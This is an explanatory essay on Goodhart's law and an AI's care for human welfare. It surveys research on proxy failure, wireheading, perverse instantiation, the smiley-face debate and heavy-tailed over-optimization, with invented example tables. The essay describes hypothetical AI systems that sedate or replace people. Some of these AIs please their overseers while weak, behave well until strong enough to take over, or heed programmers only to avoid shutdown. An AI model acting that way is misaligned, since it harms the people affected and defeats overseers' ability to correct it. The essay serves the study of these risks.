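# Optimization strength and Goodhart's law in an AI's care for human welfare

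## What is the worry about an AI that cares a little about human welfare?

Goodhart's law says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. Charles Goodhart wrote the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary management, which said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual illustration is a story from colonial India, which may not be true. The British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, retell the story and explain why the law matters so much for artificial intelligence. The harm depends on how much power goes into optimizing the measure, and AI offers a lot more of that power.

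Goodhart's law may apply to an AI's care for human beings. Suppose an AI far more capable than people comes to control most of what happens on Earth, and its goals include a real concern for human welfare. The worry is that the AI would pursue this concern by its own standard of what makes a human life go well, and that the best outcome by that standard may be one people would reject. For example, it might keep everybody in a state of permanent artificial bliss, or redesign the human race to be content with whatever it gets. Either outcome would be terrible, even though the AI cares about people and means them no harm.

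Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone, worry that there are very many ways to care a little about humanity and that few of them lead to a future people would want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want", and suppose that it devotes a millionth of everything in the universe to that one. The AI might grant every wish, with no safeguards, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or let those values change but nudge them toward its own odd tastes. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, since they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky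 and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and their own guess is that the AI would never pick up the preference at all.

Part of the trouble is that "what people want" is vague. Another part is that every preference acts alongside others. Humans who want to preserve nature might still, given the means, remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive, because they also dislike agony. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways too. Soares makes the same comparison in the comments on his post *But why would the AI kill us?* He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects that such an AI could end up building an optimized facsimile of humanity, which he does not count as survival. He and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree about how reassuring a tiny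 amount of care should be.

An AI that "cares a little" about human welfare could have exactly the right concern for people but give it little weight relative to its other goals, or it could have a concern that only partly resembles the right one. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes these cases. Its extreme example of the second is an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so would steer toward a future in which the same "best" day repeats forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this outcome is plausible, but they use it to show that an AI can share most human values and still cause a catastrophe once it can fully achieve its goals.

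### Whose standard

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI fulfilling the goal its programmers gave it in a way they never foresaw and would hate. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, traces the idea back to stories about genies and King Midas, and finds it applied to thinking machines by 1947. John Danaher goes through Bostrom's examples in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into a grin. If it is forbidden to touch the facial muscles, it may stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy may put electrodes in their pleasure centres. Bostrom adds that electrodes are rather inefficient, and that an AI maximizing pleasure might instead copy people's minds into computers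 and replay a minute of ecstasy for ever.

Danaher asks who would find the result perverse, and answers that only humans would. Bostrom says explicitly that the AI may understand that nobody intended it. The AI's final goal is still to make people happy, and the programmers' intentions matter to it only as a means to that goal, for instance because they might switch it off if it ignored them.

Let W be the AI's score for human welfare in a given outcome, and let V be the value that people themselves would place on that outcome. The part of the AI's goals that rewards W is its welfare term. In terms of Goodhart's law, W is the proxy (the measure being optimized) and V is the goal (what the proxy is compared with).

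This use of the terms stretches their usual meaning slightly. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a proxy and a goal "which the optimizer intends". Their optimizer is a regulator who wants the goal but cannot observe it well enough to act on it, and so acts on the proxy. The regulator would regret it if the proxy stopped tracking the goal. The AI would have no such regret, because it is not using W to estimate V. It makes no mistake by its own standards when it raises W and lets V collapse. W is a proxy only from people's point of view, because they were counting on the AI's care to bring about something they value. More intelligence would therefore not close the gap, since an AI that could predict V exactly would still maximize W, even knowing how much people would mind.

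V has to be the judgement of people as they are now, or at least as they would become by routes they accept. Otherwise V would rate the second bad outcome highly, because the AI built the remade humans to say they are delighted. A single number for V is also an idealization, since people disagree with each other. This hardly matters for the extreme cases, because most people would presumably reject permanent sedation or replacement whatever else they disagree about.

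A case from Bostrom shows how someone could have come to trust W. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do that is to behave much as the sponsor hoped, by giving helpful answers, having a charming personality and earning plenty of money. The sponsor grows more pleased as the AI grows more capable, until the AI is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more completely. The AI's goal stayed the same while its options changed. A reader's comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the general claim that an AI's care for "something about humans" might correlate strongly with keeping humans alive and well at low intelligence, but stop correlating with it under superintelligent levels of optimization. If that is right, the key variable is how hard the AI optimizes, and it needs a definition.

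### How to measure optimization strength

Optimization strength is how far selection moves the outcome from what would have happened without it. The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n options at random, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. Researchers use it on language models, where the options are n answers to the same question and a second model scores them. At n = 1 there is no optimization. As n grows, the winner comes from a smaller fraction of the possible options, roughly the top 1/n. Even a small n can have an effect. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, picking the best of four answers gave a significant boost on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n as high as 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

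Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines the strength of an optimization by the share of all options that score at least as well as the one the optimizer reached. If that share is q, the strength is log2(1/q) bits. Each additional bit halves q, so reaching the top half of outcomes takes one bit, the top thousandth about ten, and the top millionth about twenty.

Many experiments report a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved the probability distribution over options from where it started. If the optimizer draws at random from the top share q, the KL divergence is log(1/q), the same number of bits as the earlier measure gives. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; 8.5 bits) at n = 1,000.

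These numbers all depend on more than the outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of the proposals, includes in its general set-up a default distribution, which describes what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Changing the default changes the number of bits for the same outcome. The bits also measure how small the target was rather than how much effort it took to hit, and a small target can be easy to hit for someone who knows where it is. Comparing methods is risky too. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model step by step toward higher scores, used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the two.

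### Six plans

In this example, an AI is choosing among six plans for humanity. All the numbers are invented. W and V run from 0 to 100. The cost is how much the plan takes away from the AI's other goals, in arbitrary units, and the share is how often the plan turns up among the plans that people would ordinarily consider. The last column, calculated from the shares, gives the bits of optimization needed to reach each plan when selecting by W.

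| Plan | W (AI's score) | V (people's valuation) | Cost | Share | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Leave people alone | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| B. End disease and poverty | 70 | 75 | 30 | 40% | 0.7 |
| C. Also improve education, work and company | 80 | 80 | 60 | 18.9% | 2.3 |
| D. Give everyone a mood drug | 88 | 55 | 5 | 1% | 6.5 |
| E. Stimulate everyone's pleasure centres permanently | 99 | 5 | 3 | 0.09% | 10.0 |
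| F. Replace humans with minds built for contentment | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 13.3 |

Plans A, B and C make up 98.9% of the distribution, and W is a very good proxy for V among them. It ranks the three plans as people would and is always within five points of V. Someone who had only seen the AI choose among plans like these would have good reason to call its values humane. B and C are improvements in the ordinary sense, changes that people today would recognize and endorse as making lives better.

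W and V start to rank the options differently at D, the mood drug. It scores higher than better schools and better company on W but much lower on V, though people would still mildly prefer it to being left alone. E and F are the degenerate outcomes, which score very high on W but which people would reject. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways in which a proxy and a goal can diverge, and the table doesn't specify which one applies.

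A pure maximizer of W picks F because it has the highest score, even though F is only one plan in 10,000 and beats E by a single point. An agent that cares only about W ignores the costs. They start to matter once welfare has to compete with other goals, and in this table the plans that people would hate have much lower costs than the ones they would like. That difference is an assumption of the example, but not an arbitrary one. If Anyone Builds It argues that flourishing people are seldom the most efficient solution to a problem, and it seems likely that a contented mind built to order would need less than a human being with a job, friends and an education.

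Best-of-n, which picks the plan with the highest W from n random draws, is an example of less than full maximization. With four draws, the chosen plan is C or higher about 59% of the time, and it is E or F only about 0.4% of the time. With 10,000 draws, F turns up at least once, and is therefore chosen, about 63% of the time. Such figures have to be calculated directly for a table this short, because the standard KL formula for best-of-n is inaccurate when there are few distinct options. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes an example in which the formula grows without limit while the true divergence never exceeds log 2. Here the true divergence cannot exceed 13.3 bits, its value when F is chosen with certainty.

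One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* blames the maximizing, arguing that people settle for options that are good enough, that sensibly designed minds would do the same, and that everyone should stop worrying about maximizers. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no amount of caring helps unless the AI cares about people in precisely the right way. They disagree about whether an AI has to optimize W very hard before it arrives at something like E or F, or whether fairly weak selection can lead there too. They also disagree about whether an AI with milder care, which stopped at good enough or kept to the sort of plan that people ordinarily consider, would stay with plans like B and C.

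## In what ways can a welfare measure come apart from what people value?

How hard an AI can optimize W before people suffer depends on why W and V diverge. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) lists four ways a proxy can fail under optimization: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave each a formal model. The four kinds of failure respond very differently to stronger optimization.

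### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose that a welfare measure, W, equals what people value, V, plus some noise. The noise could be error in a measuring instrument or, in an AI that judges welfare by its own standard, anything that changes the score without mattering to people, such as a slight fondness for laughter of a certain pitch. An AI that picks the plan with the highest W selects partly for V and partly for noise, so the plan will usually be less good than its score suggests. This is regressional Goodhart, and Garrabrant counts regression to the mean and the winner's curse as examples of it.

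The simplest model has exact answers. Let V and the noise be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0. Then the expected V of a plan that scores w is

E[V | W = w] = w × var(V) / (var(V) + var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the expected V is half of W. The table shows this for best-of-n sampling, with both variances set to 1.

| Draws | W of the winner | V of the winner | V if people had chosen by V itself |
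|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between W and V grows with every row, but so does V. Selecting by W always gets about 71% of the improvement that selecting by V would get. This is why Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four kinds, and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ. Someone who faces only this kind should still choose the option with the highest proxy value. The result depends on the bell curve, and it can fail if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve.

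Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains the same effect with a scatter plot. Two correlated measures form an ellipse with rounded ends, so the point farthest to the right is not the highest, though it is usually fairly high. Garrabrant gives the example of basketball. Height helps, but the best player is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good.

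This is mostly reassuring for human welfare. If the AI's standard differed from people's only by independent, well-behaved noise, stronger optimization would keep improving people's future and would not lead to permanent sedation, though that future would fall further and further short of the best possible one.

### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy's score is so high that its usual link to the goal no longer holds. Garrabrant illustrates this with height as a proxy for basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Garrabrant also gives the example of the human taste for sugar, which served people well while sugar was scarce and came with nutritious food, but made them less healthy once they could have as much as they liked.

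Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. One is model insufficiency, where a single rule connects the proxy and the goal everywhere, but the learner saw only a small range and learned a simplified version of the rule. In machine learning, this often happens when a system fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are tiny in the data it has seen.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let p be the amount of pleasure in a life, and suppose people value that life at V = p − p²/100. Suppose also that everyone who has ever lived has had a p between 0 and 5. In that range the squared term subtracts at most 0.25, so an AI that learned about welfare by watching people could easily end up with W = p as its welfare measure. Raising W also raises V until p reaches 50, ten times the most anyone has had. Beyond that point V falls, and at p = 100 people would value the life no more than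 one with no pleasure.

The other cause is a change of regime, where the goal relates to the proxy in one way below some threshold and in another way above it. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x when the metric M is at most a, and G = M + y when it is higher. Their example is wind speed, whose relationship with height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone could learn the correct relationship within that layer and still be wrong about the air above it.

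Pleasure might have a threshold like this. Up to a certain level, it comes from friends, food, work and play, and a life with more pleasure tends to contain more of those. Beyond that level, perhaps only direct brain stimulation can increase it, and a life with more pleasure no longer includes the friends and the work. The six plans from the earlier example follow this pattern. V is close to W for the ordinary plans (A, B and C), but falls below W by 33 points for the mood drug (D), 94 for permanent stimulation of the pleasure centres (E) and 100 for replacing humans with contented minds (F).

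This would be hard to predict from the statistics. If each plan is weighted by its share of the distribution, W and V have a correlation of 0.99 among A, B and C. Adding the other three plans lowers it only to 0.92, because they make up just 1.1% of the total. Yet the two plans with the highest W have the lowest V. If all plans are weighted equally, the correlation is −0.62. Garrabrant makes the general point that very high values of a proxy are rare in nature, so they can coincide with low values of the goal without eliminating the correlation.

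Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a threshold below which the optimizer rules options out. Suppose the AI sets a threshold on W and picks at random, in proportion to the shares, from the plans that reach it. The average V is 65.7 with no threshold, 76.1 with a threshold of 70, and 78.4 with a threshold of 80. It then falls to 50.4 at 88 and 4.5 at 99. So the first 2.3 bits of optimization help people, and further selection starts to hurt them somewhere between 2.3 and 6.5 bits.

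The table's numbers were chosen to produce this pattern, but Garrabrant gives a mathematical example in which the reversal comes only from a limit on what is possible. W and V are correlated variables that follow bell curves, and only points inside a large disk centred on the average are feasible. Best-of-n sampling then selects the point with the highest W. At first, a larger n finds points that are better on both measures. As n goes to infinity, the selected point approaches the place on the disk's edge where W is highest and V is only average, because the boundary, rather than the correlation, now determines which point is selected.

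How soon this happens depends on the correlation and the disk's radius. With a correlation of 0.9 and a radius of five standard deviations, a rough calculation puts V's peak at about three standard deviations above average, after several thousand draws (about 12 bits). After a few hundred billion draws (38 bits), V is still about two standard deviations above average. Extremal Goodhart can therefore be slow and mild, as here, or abrupt and total, as with the six plans. In both examples, things go wrong only under fairly strong selection, which is why Garrabrant's remedies for this type, such as quantilization (picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of normal options), all avoid selecting only for the very highest scores.

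### Causal Goodhart

Garrabrant uses the term "causal Goodhart" for cases where an intervention raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. For example, someone might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball in order to grow. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem disappears when one only selects a world in which the proxy happens to be high, without doing anything to raise it.

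Suppose a life going well makes a person feel content, and feeling content leads the person to report being satisfied. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where an intervention can break the link between proxy and goal, and each has a version in this example.

If W counts reports of satisfaction, an AI can change only the reports, perhaps by training everybody to give the same cheerful answer. This is metric manipulation, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to a teacher changing students' grades. Their second case is intervening on an intermediary, a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. An AI that gives everyone a mood drug intervenes on contentment. People sincerely report more satisfaction because they feel better, but their lives haven't changed, and the reports no longer carry any information about those lives.

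The third case is an intervention on a shared cause. Good health makes people cheerful, and it also lets them do the things they value. An AI that scores cheerfulness might begin by curing every disease, which would raise W and V together. Once everybody is healthy, the remaining differences in cheerfulness come mostly from temperament, which may have little to do with how well a life is going. A second round of optimization would then target something people hardly care about. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that pushing further can be counterproductive, but that the overall result need not be worse than no optimization at all.

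Which of these an AI would do depends on what W rewards. The AI gains nothing by falsifying reports if W rewards contentment itself, but if W rewards reports, the AI doesn't need to make anyone content. The more steps there are between people's lives and what W rewards, the more ways the AI has to raise W without improving those lives.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart can occur without any uncertainty or mistake about how the world works, so a better understanding would not prevent it. For example, building enough windmills in a windy place will slow the wind there, however good the original measurements were.

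Causal failures also depend more on what the AI can do than on bits of optimization. Reaching the mood drug takes 6.5 bits in the six-plan example, but only because people seldom consider it. An AI that began by asking what causes contentment might think of the drug first. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, because most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. An AI that controls most of what happens on Earth does act in that kind of environment.

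### Adversarial Goodhart and objections to the taxonomy

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. If an AI sends help wherever it would raise W the most, people have a reason to exaggerate how much they would gain, and the help goes to those who do so most convincingly. Campbell's law, which is closely related to Goodhart's, describes how social indicators become corrupted in this way once decisions depend on them. The incentive grows as more depends on W, but the adversary may need little optimizing power. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, even weak selection by the adversary is enough, because the regulator's own selection on the metric then produces the rest of the effect. Garrabrant also counts as adversarial Goodhart an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to take over, but that case involves deception, which an AI with sincere but strange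 values would not need.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's taxonomy, argues that regressional Goodhart is not really Goodhart's law, because the law is about a measure that stops working once it becomes a target. In the basketball example, height is an imperfect measure before anyone selects on it and is no worse afterwards, since a seven-footer is still better on average than a shorter player. The reply considers the category obvious if it means only that people can't perfectly optimize what they can't perfectly measure, and suggests keeping the word "Goodhart" for losses beyond that unavoidable error. It calls the adversarial category good but extremely broad compared with the others, and suggests ways to subdivide it.

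Whether the complaint about regressional Goodhart is right depends partly on which statistic one uses. In the model with equal variances, the correlation between W and V is 0.71 over all plans but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by W, so this regularity weakens a lot under selection. But expected V is half of W in the top 1% just as it is elsewhere, and that is the rule that matters to someone who wants a high V. The reply also mentions the falling correlation, but expresses doubt that Garrabrant had it in mind.

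David Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had already conceded or addressed many of these points in their paper. They do acknowledge in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. However the terminology is settled, the objection is useful for thinking about welfare. The regressional case is the only one that would not turn an AI's care into a catastrophe, at least while the noise is well behaved, so leaving it out makes it clearer that the danger comes from the other cases.

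Other critics classify Goodhart failures differently. Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, finds the earlier classifications too abstract for AI and separates mechanisms from processes, which Garrabrant's list mixes together. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, traces every Goodhart failure to a false belief about causes. People can be wrong about which variables affect which, what form the effect takes, or how much of it is chance. Mateusz agrees with Garrabrant that noise added to the goal is fairly harmless, because it doesn't change which action is best.

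Mateusz's scheme doesn't fit this case well, because the people who trusted the AI hold the false beliefs, not the AI itself. Perhaps they thought that the AI valued good lives when it actually valued contentment, or that it would go on valuing good lives in conditions nobody had observed.

### Smiling faces

One of the oldest arguments about such measures concerns a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard wanted such machines to love all humans unconditionally. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what they had learned into far more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had led to it. Hibbard saw some of the risk and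 warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky thought the proposal would be fatal. In 2003 he objected on a mailing list that an imaginary drug, "euphoride", or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy the machine's goal. In a later book chapter he asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

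*Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses that term for the hypothesis that the best outcome by most goals people might write down or teach lies at some weird extreme of what is possible. If W always rises with the amount of something, it is highest when there is as much of that thing as possible. An AI that maximizes the number of smiles, and has a fixed amount of matter to make them from, can double the number by halving the size of each. Its goal sets no minimum size, so it makes them as small as physics allows. Arbital credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, an AI that maximized human safety alone would drive human freedom to zero.

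Patching the goal may not help much. If the designers forbid any smile smaller than a human face, the AI looks for the highest-scoring option that remains, which is likely to be another extreme, such as a planet covered in life-sized masks. According to Arbital's entry, the problem might also stay hidden while the AI is weak, as it did in Bostrom's case of the project sponsor. The hypothesis assumes that the AI's goals leave out something people care about. If the goals covered everything people care about, there would be no neglected feature to push to an extreme, and the highest-scoring outcome would be a good one.

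In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that being able to tell two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. A superintelligence would certainly see that a molecular smiley differs from a human smile, but whether it counts the smiley as a smile depends on the concept it learned. Its training examples fit a huge number of concepts, many of which include smileys. Hibbard finds the right answer obvious because he judges by his own values, which the examples never fully conveyed.

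Yudkowsky then grants, for the sake of argument, that the AI learned a concept covering exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI was weak, it would make its programmers smile by pleasing them, because it had no other way. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. I think this is the better argument because it shows that smiles are the wrong thing to value even if the AI identifies them perfectly.

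*SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) contains a stronger answer than the one about stupidity. Hibbard argued that an intelligent mind would build a rich model of what makes people happy, including family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and would act on it. He wrote that babies first love their mothers for warmth and milk, and that these simple values grow into much richer ones. He liked to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and he wrote that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. In June 2006 he also revised the proposal so that the machine would keep learning to recognize humans and their emotions, instead of having that recognition hard-wired (Hibbard, 2006).

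The disagreement is over whether the rich model changes what the AI values or only how it gets smiles. If the AI still values only smiles, it will treat family and friendship as one way to get them, and will drop that way when it finds an easier one. If its values grow along with its understanding, as Hibbard thought a child's do, then W itself moves toward V. His example shows that this can happen in humans, but not that it would happen in a machine.

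### Why theories of welfare split at the extremes

Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, gives a reason to doubt that a more thoughtful measure of welfare than the smile would be safer. He begins with surveys of happiness around the world. Scandinavian countries come out on top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do when people report how much positive emotion they feel. African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives, and Australia does well on low rates of depression.

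Happiness is still a real concept, because everybody agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that people learn the word from clear cases like these, in which all the ingredients of happiness are high or low together. These cases don't settle how much each ingredient counts, so different people form slightly different concepts. One person might rank Finland above Costa Rica and another the reverse, though both rank Costa Rica far above North Korea. They could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they meant different things.

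He thinks moral theories work the same way. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people judged the theories by how well they fitted such cases. But taken to the limit, utilitarianism means filling the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious ethic might mean singing hymns forever.

The main philosophical theories of welfare show the same pattern when applied to the six plans. According to all of them, ending disease and poverty is better than leaving people alone. But a hedonist, who thinks welfare is pleasure, would have to rate permanent stimulation close to the top. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants would have trouble faulting the lives of minds built to want only what they have, even if they objected to how those minds replaced us. Someone who thinks friendship, knowledge and achievement matter in themselves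 would reject both plans. An AI's W could therefore be a theory that some philosophers defend and still lead to an outcome that most people would hate.

Alexander comes to doubt his grip-strength metaphor by the end of the essay. The person with the strongest grip still has a very strong arm, but a universe of euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination from a religious point of view, not the second-best outcome. He switches to a map of the San Francisco area's trains. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it makes no difference which one a passenger takes, but after that they run to opposite ends of the region. In Garrabrant's terms, grip and arm strength are a regressional case and the trains are an extremal one. A welfare proxy that fails like grip strength still gives people a good future, though it could have been better, while one that fails like the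 trains gives them a future they never wanted.

The problem also affects V, what people actually value. Alexander finds that his own intuitions try to follow several moral theories at once, so when the theories diverge, every outcome they lead to strikes him as repugnant. There may be no fact about what people would value most in a world where anything is possible. It is easier to say what they would reject, and easier still to say which improvements on their present lives they would welcome.

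Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objects that positive emotion and meaning may not go together even in ordinary cases. He suggests they could be negatively correlated, since the most meaningful lives often involve a constant struggle against adversity. He quotes a chief executive who describes crushing stress in a job he finds deeply worthwhile, and a soldier who loved the war he also hated. By choosing other examples, Guzey can also draw a diagram with no trade-off. He concludes that such diagrams prove very little, because nobody can survey all the ways to live.

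His evidence is anecdotal, and combat is an unusual case. But if he is even partly right, people would start to lose some meaning with the first improvements made by an AI that rewarded positive emotion, long before it reached any extreme. Alexander's own surveys point in that direction. Finland and Costa Rica are both ordinary places, but which one is happier depends on the kind of happiness measured, so a government that wanted to imitate the happier one would have to decide which kind it meant.

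## Is there a point at which more optimization starts to do harm?

When the AI's score W equals what people value, V, plus independent noise that follows a bell curve, selecting harder on W always brings more V. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, asked whether this still holds when the noise has a different distribution. They kept W = V + X, where X is the error, and kept V and X independent. They then studied how the average V of all options whose W exceeds some threshold changes as the threshold rises without limit.

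It depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how fast the probability of extreme values shrinks. If large errors become rare faster than exponentially, as they do on a bell curve, V keeps rising for as long as there are better options to find. If the error X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, V may rise at first, but it eventually sinks back to its average among unselected options, because the later selection only finds larger errors. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart, though "catastrophic" is a bit strong, since people end up no worse off than with a random option.

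Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the exact condition. X has to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: if the sum of two independent errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. And for some power p greater than 1, the ratio

t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t)

has to go to zero as t grows. In other words, high values of V must become rare faster than large errors do, by more than a factor of t.

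### Where high scores are cheapest

Selecting on W favors a high total of V and X, regardless of how much each contributes, so it produces whichever mixture takes the fewest bits of optimization to find.

On a bell curve, each further standard deviation above average takes more optimization to reach than the one before. Reaching 4 standard deviations takes about 15 bits, and going from 4 to 5 takes nearly 7 more. If V and X both follow bell curves, an option with a high W will usually have a moderate amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is much rarer than a moderate amount of both.

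Now suppose that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. Raising the error from 4 to 5 takes about one bit, and raising it from 100 to 101 takes about 0.04. Each step takes fewer bits than the last, so reaching a very high total takes the fewest bits when all of it comes from one source. A score of 20 takes about 13 bits if it comes from X alone, but almost 300 if it comes from V alone and V follows a standard bell curve.

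Whether heavy tails cause harm depends on whether V or the error has the heavier tail. Thomas and Kwa point out that if V does, the theorem works in reverse, and selection finds options whose scores come almost entirely from V. If the two tails are equally heavy, a very high score comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from error, with equal probability.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

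El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, tried several distributions in the same model and found quite different curves. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization becomes useless, from a strong one, where it becomes harmful. When V lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, V rises and then levels off, which is the weak kind. When V and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between W and V among the top options also goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and V keeps rising. When the error follows a power law, V rises and then falls sharply.

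An example with invented numbers shows the last case. Suppose V is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error is always at least 0.01 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.01/x)³. Over all options, the correlation between W and V is above 0.999.

| Minimum W | Bits of selection | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 1.006 | 6.8 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 14.3 | 0.92 |
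| 1.5 | 19.1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 29.7 | 0.53 |

More optimization starts to do harm just before 7 bits. By that point, selection finds options close to the best that exist. V can't rise any further, so any higher score has to come from error. Above a threshold of t = 1.01, the average V is exactly t/(2t − 1), which falls toward 0.5 as t increases.

Among the very top options, W and V are even negatively correlated. An option with a lower V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. The options that pass the threshold by the widest margin are therefore disproportionately those with a lower V.

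El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that, with errors like these, harm begins when the fraction of options selected falls below the standard deviation of the error divided by that of V. With a correlation of 0.9 between W and V, this means stopping at the top 49%. With 0.99 it means stopping at the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. It puts the turning point in the table at the top 3%, but the actual point is near the top 0.9%.

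The rule can also be badly wrong. When V also follows a power law, but one with a lighter tail than the error's, harm can begin much later. In one such case they found that it began at about 22 bits, where the rule would have suggested 8. In their computations for log-normal errors, V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. So even this very simple model may have no turning point, one, or several.

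*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) redefines these terms by where V ends up. Goodhart's law is benign if V still goes to its maximum even though the correlation vanishes, as with bell curves. It is weak if V stays below its maximum, and strong if V goes to its minimum. The example in the table is strong by the 2024 definition because the correlation turns negative, but only weak by the 2025 definition because V ends at 0.5 rather than 0.

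### Staying close to normal behaviour

One precaution is to keep the AI's behavior close to what it was before. Developers already do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model toward a score learned from people's ratings. They subtract a penalty from the score for KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the score stays reliable when the model's behavior is close to the original's.

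Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. If the score is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some way of behaving achieves both. The model almost always behaves as before, but very occasionally does something with an extremely high score. With the 1/x³ errors from before, a model could do something with an error above 100,000 once in 10,000 times. That would raise its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0024 nats, or 0.0035 bits. Its average V would hardly change, since it would behave as before the other 9,999 times.

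If V and X are independent and light-tailed, the KL penalty works, and loosening it lets V rise without limit, provided V has no ceiling. The result for heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together, in which case V might grow too.

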